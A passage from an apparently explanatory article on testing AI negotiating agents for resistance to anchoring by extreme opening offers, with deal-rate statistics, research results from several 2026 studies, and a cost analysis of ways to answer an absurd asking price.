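| Slope, informative openings | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | None |
| Accepts the fair offer | 96% | 95% | 62% | 96% |
| Reaches a deal | 90% | 89% | 60% | 24% |
| Average gain per deal | $500 | $900 | $800 | $1,100 |
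| Average gain per negotiation | $450 | $801 | $480 | $264 |

Only the remedy that reduces the opening offer's effect on the counteroffer passes the test. The remedy that lowers every counteroffer raises the average gain per negotiation from $450 to $480, so a company that looked only at savings might approve it. But a seller who opens at $20,000 still gets a counteroffer $1,600 higher than one who opens at $12,000, and the agent now rejects many fair offers.

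An agent that refuses high openings gets the best deals when it closes one, but the worst overall result. It makes no counteroffers after a high opening, so there is no slope of counteroffer against opening to measure. A tester who treated the missing slope as zero would pass this agent even though it had lost three-quarters of its possible deals.

Before testing, the principal should set limits on both the slope (here 0.05 in either direction) and the drop in the deal rate (perhaps 5 percentage points). Checking the deal rate takes many runs. With 280 runs of each version, the confidence interval for a change in a 90% deal rate extends about 5 points either way, so an observed drop of one point could be a true drop of six. With 1,000 runs of each, it extends about 2.6 points either way, so the same observed drop would pass because the interval ends at a drop of about 3.6 points.

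### Tougher agents that do worse

A model can learn to bargain harder and still gain less overall, as happened in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model, selling to GPT-4.1, closed 97.3% of the negotiations in which both sides could gain. It took 39.4% of the surplus in those deals, or about 38% of all the surplus available. After training, it closed only 49.3%. It took at most 68% of the surplus in completed deals at any price level, and so no more than 34% of all the surplus available.

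The 8-billion-parameter seller did benefit, as its share rose from 32.5% to 60.6% while its deal rate fell by only 9.8 points. Bergemann and colleagues then trained both models further by trial and error, rewarding them for surplus but giving them zero whenever talks failed, even if leaving was the right decision. The larger seller went back to closing 99.0% of deals, but its share of the surplus fell back to 40.2%. The experiment shows how toughness can backfire, but it did not vary the opening offers, so it does not show whether either model became more resistant.

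An agent can get better prices without losing deals. In the same project's tournament of five leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate, as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then conceded faster than the others. So if a remedy makes an agent lose deals, its builder can't assume that the loss was necessary to get better terms.

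### Agents that ignore everything

An agent can have a slope of zero because it ignores everything the other side does, so the test includes informative openings. *LLM Rationalis?* varied how good each side's alternative was and how much time pressure it faced, differences that people usually adjust to. In the version that left out details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $225,000, the seller's minimum, in all six combinations, including one where only the seller was in a strong position.

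Fixed schedules of offers carry the same risk. A buyer whose offers always start at $8,000 correctly has a slope of zero after random openings, but it also has a slope of zero after informative ones, when its offers should change. To pass, the software would have to recalculate the schedule whenever the agent receives a new appraisal.

The test for fair offers also needs bad offers, because an agent that accepts everything would pass without them. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a Qwen3 model represent different groups, each able to veto a plan. They approved all 37 plans that helped everyone. When a plan would have made one group lose points, that group's representative voted no all 83 times. This is an excellent record, but 37 approvals in a row are still consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 8% for plans that help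 everyone.

But good voting did not guarantee agreement. Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone when the copy choosing the plan had no summary of how many groups would gain from each option. With the summary, 31 did. An agent that judges offers well may still need help making offers that the other side can accept.

Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for these measurements. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

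### How to reply to an extreme offer

A remedy also has to specify what the agent does when it hears an absurd price. Suppose the van seller asks $20,000. She may be bluffing, or she may mean it, either because she is mistaken about the market or because the van has something valuable that the listing left out. Each reply has different costs:

| Reply | Cost if she is bluffing | Cost if she means it |
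|---|---|---|
| Ignore the price and keep talking | She may think $20,000 is within reach | The agent doesn't learn why she wants so much |
| Counter from its own estimate | A few rounds of waiting for her to come down | The low offer may offend her and end a worthwhile deal |
| Ask for reasons | Weak reasons may persuade the agent to pay more | A little time |
| Leave | The whole gain from a deal | Nothing if her price is simply too high, but a good purchase if the van is worth it |

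An agent that ignores the seller's price leaves it as the only number under discussion, even though the agent looks resistant. Program on Negotiation's *Dealing with Difficult People* warns that a negotiator who doesn't object to an extreme offer has arguably agreed to negotiate at a disadvantage. It recommends first asking what motivates the offer.

In experiments with people, Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting (2023, *Beyond the First Offer*) found that counteroffers influence the final price in the same way as first offers, but less strongly. More aggressive counteroffers also left both sides less satisfied, which matters to a company that will buy from the same supplier again.

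The agent should base this counteroffer on its own estimate and not try to match the seller's exaggeration. In Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win*, the psychologist Adam Galinsky describes answering a $10,000 price for two rugs with an equally absurd $100. The seller dropped to $5,000, and they settled at $1,500. Galinsky knew roughly what such rugs were worth. His one success also doesn't show how often this tactic ends the talks. An agent that lowers its offer whenever the seller raises hers is still basing its offer on hers. Its slope is negative, and it fails the test if the slope is below −0.05.

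Asking for reasons can help human buyers. In *Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion*, Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy had students make counteroffers to a seller who wanted $190,000 for an apartment. The average counteroffer was $131,100 when the seller gave only the price, and $116,947 when the seller added that the building was renovated, had an elevator and stood near a park. Maaravi and colleagues argue that these reasons prompted the students, who had also read about the apartment's drawbacks, to look for counterarguments. They expected no such benefit for the buyer when counterarguments were hard to find. An agent that asks for reasons should therefore have a list of the item's faults in its prompt, although nobody has shown that this works for models as it does for people.

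Whether the agent should ask sellers to explain a high opening price depends on how easily it is persuaded. Suppose nine in ten sellers who open this high are bluffing. The tenth seller's van has refrigeration equipment that the listing doesn't mention, and the principal would gain $1,000 by buying the van, but an immediate low counteroffer would drive that seller away. Asking first saves that deal, which adds an average of $100 per negotiation. However, the bluffers will also give reasons. If those reasons make the agent pay $50 more than it would have by countering at once, the average cost is $45 and asking is worthwhile. If they make it pay $200 more, the average cost is $180 and the agent does better not to ask. The break-even point is about $111 more per bluffer.

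The agent could also do both in one message. It could offer $8,000, mention the prices of similar vans, and invite evidence rather than a sales pitch by saying that it will reconsider if the seller sends an inspection report.

Leaving makes sense when the seller's minimum is above the agent's limit. An extreme opening can be a sign of that but rarely proves it on its own, and people who walk out over an insulting offer may lose a good deal. An agent that leaves often may also still accept bad deals. In a version of their benchmark where agents bought goods for resale, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, yet lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed.

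### Other roles and products

An agent that passes as a buyer needs a separate test as a seller, because the justified response to an opening offer can differ between the roles. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, for example, only the buyer's opening carried information about demand, so the seller had a reason to respond to the other side's opening that the buyer lacked.

Models also bargain differently as buyers than as sellers. *LLM Rationalis?* uses a rigidity index that is near 0 when a negotiator concedes steadily and near 1 when it concedes in a short burst. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.01 as a buyer and 0.58 as a seller, while people scored 0.64 and 0.72. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, some negotiations had no price that suited both sides. GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of these negotiations as a buyer but in 2.3% as a seller, and in 11.5% as a seller when the buyer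 was o3. A test in one role against a mild opponent would have missed most of this weakness.

Results for one kind of product may partly carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues repeated their benchmark with eleven models and price histories for 831 Amazon products. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before (a correlation of 0.90), but stronger models' scores tended to rise and weaker models' scores tended to fall. All eleven were also less affected by the tone of the other side's messages, perhaps because they now had a reference price for each product. If susceptibility follows the same pattern, a test in one market could show which of two agents is more resistant, but a slope of 0.04 in that market wouldn't guarantee a slope below 0.05 in another.

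Averages can also hide a weakness at particular prices. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, while o3 kept between 44% and 50% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the wider bargaining ranges on expensive items, which leave more room for mistakes. The acceptance test should therefore include cheap items with narrow ranges and report their results separately.

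### The same agent in another language

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) tested whether instructions to a negotiator have the same effect in English and Korean. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargained over 12 Craigslist items, with translated prompts and the same prices in both languages. The seller always opened at the listing price. Some buyers' prompts told them to cooperate, some told them to hold firmly to their target price, and the rest said nothing about style. Half of the sellers urgently needed cash. There were 430 usable negotiations.

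The buyers' first offers were almost identical in the two languages. They differed by 2.4% of the distance between the buyer's and seller's targets, which could be due to chance. But sellers went on to concede an extra 35% of that distance in Korean, and 77.3% of the Korean negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 52.5% of the English ones. A test that stopped at the first counteroffer would not have detected these later differences.

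Buyers told to hold firm reached a deal 34.0% of the time in English and 59.7% in Korean, while cooperative buyers reached one 98.6% of the time in both languages. A prompt that makes an agent suitably tough in one language could therefore make it lose many more deals in another.

Some of the English failures show that an agent can look resistant because it misunderstood its instructions. With no style instruction and no urgent seller, only 11.1% of English negotiations ended in a deal. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer treated its target price as a hard limit and walked away, typically within eight turns. Such an agent would reject many prices its principal would gladly pay. The fair-offer test would catch this mistake if the fair price were above the agent's target.

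Eom and Khandwekar got similar but weaker results when Qwen3.7 Flash played both sides. The deal rate was 13.9 points higher in Korean, with a confidence interval that reached zero, and sellers again conceded more. With only 12 items, the exact size of these effects is uncertain. Both sides always used the same language, so the difference could come from the buyer, the seller or both. Some of it may also reflect how forceful the translated instructions sounded.

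The opening offer was always the listing price, so the experiment doesn't show whether susceptibility to the opening offer differs between languages. To find out, a tester could use a scripted seller with the same random openings and later prices in each language. Any difference in the results would then come from the buying agent or the translation.
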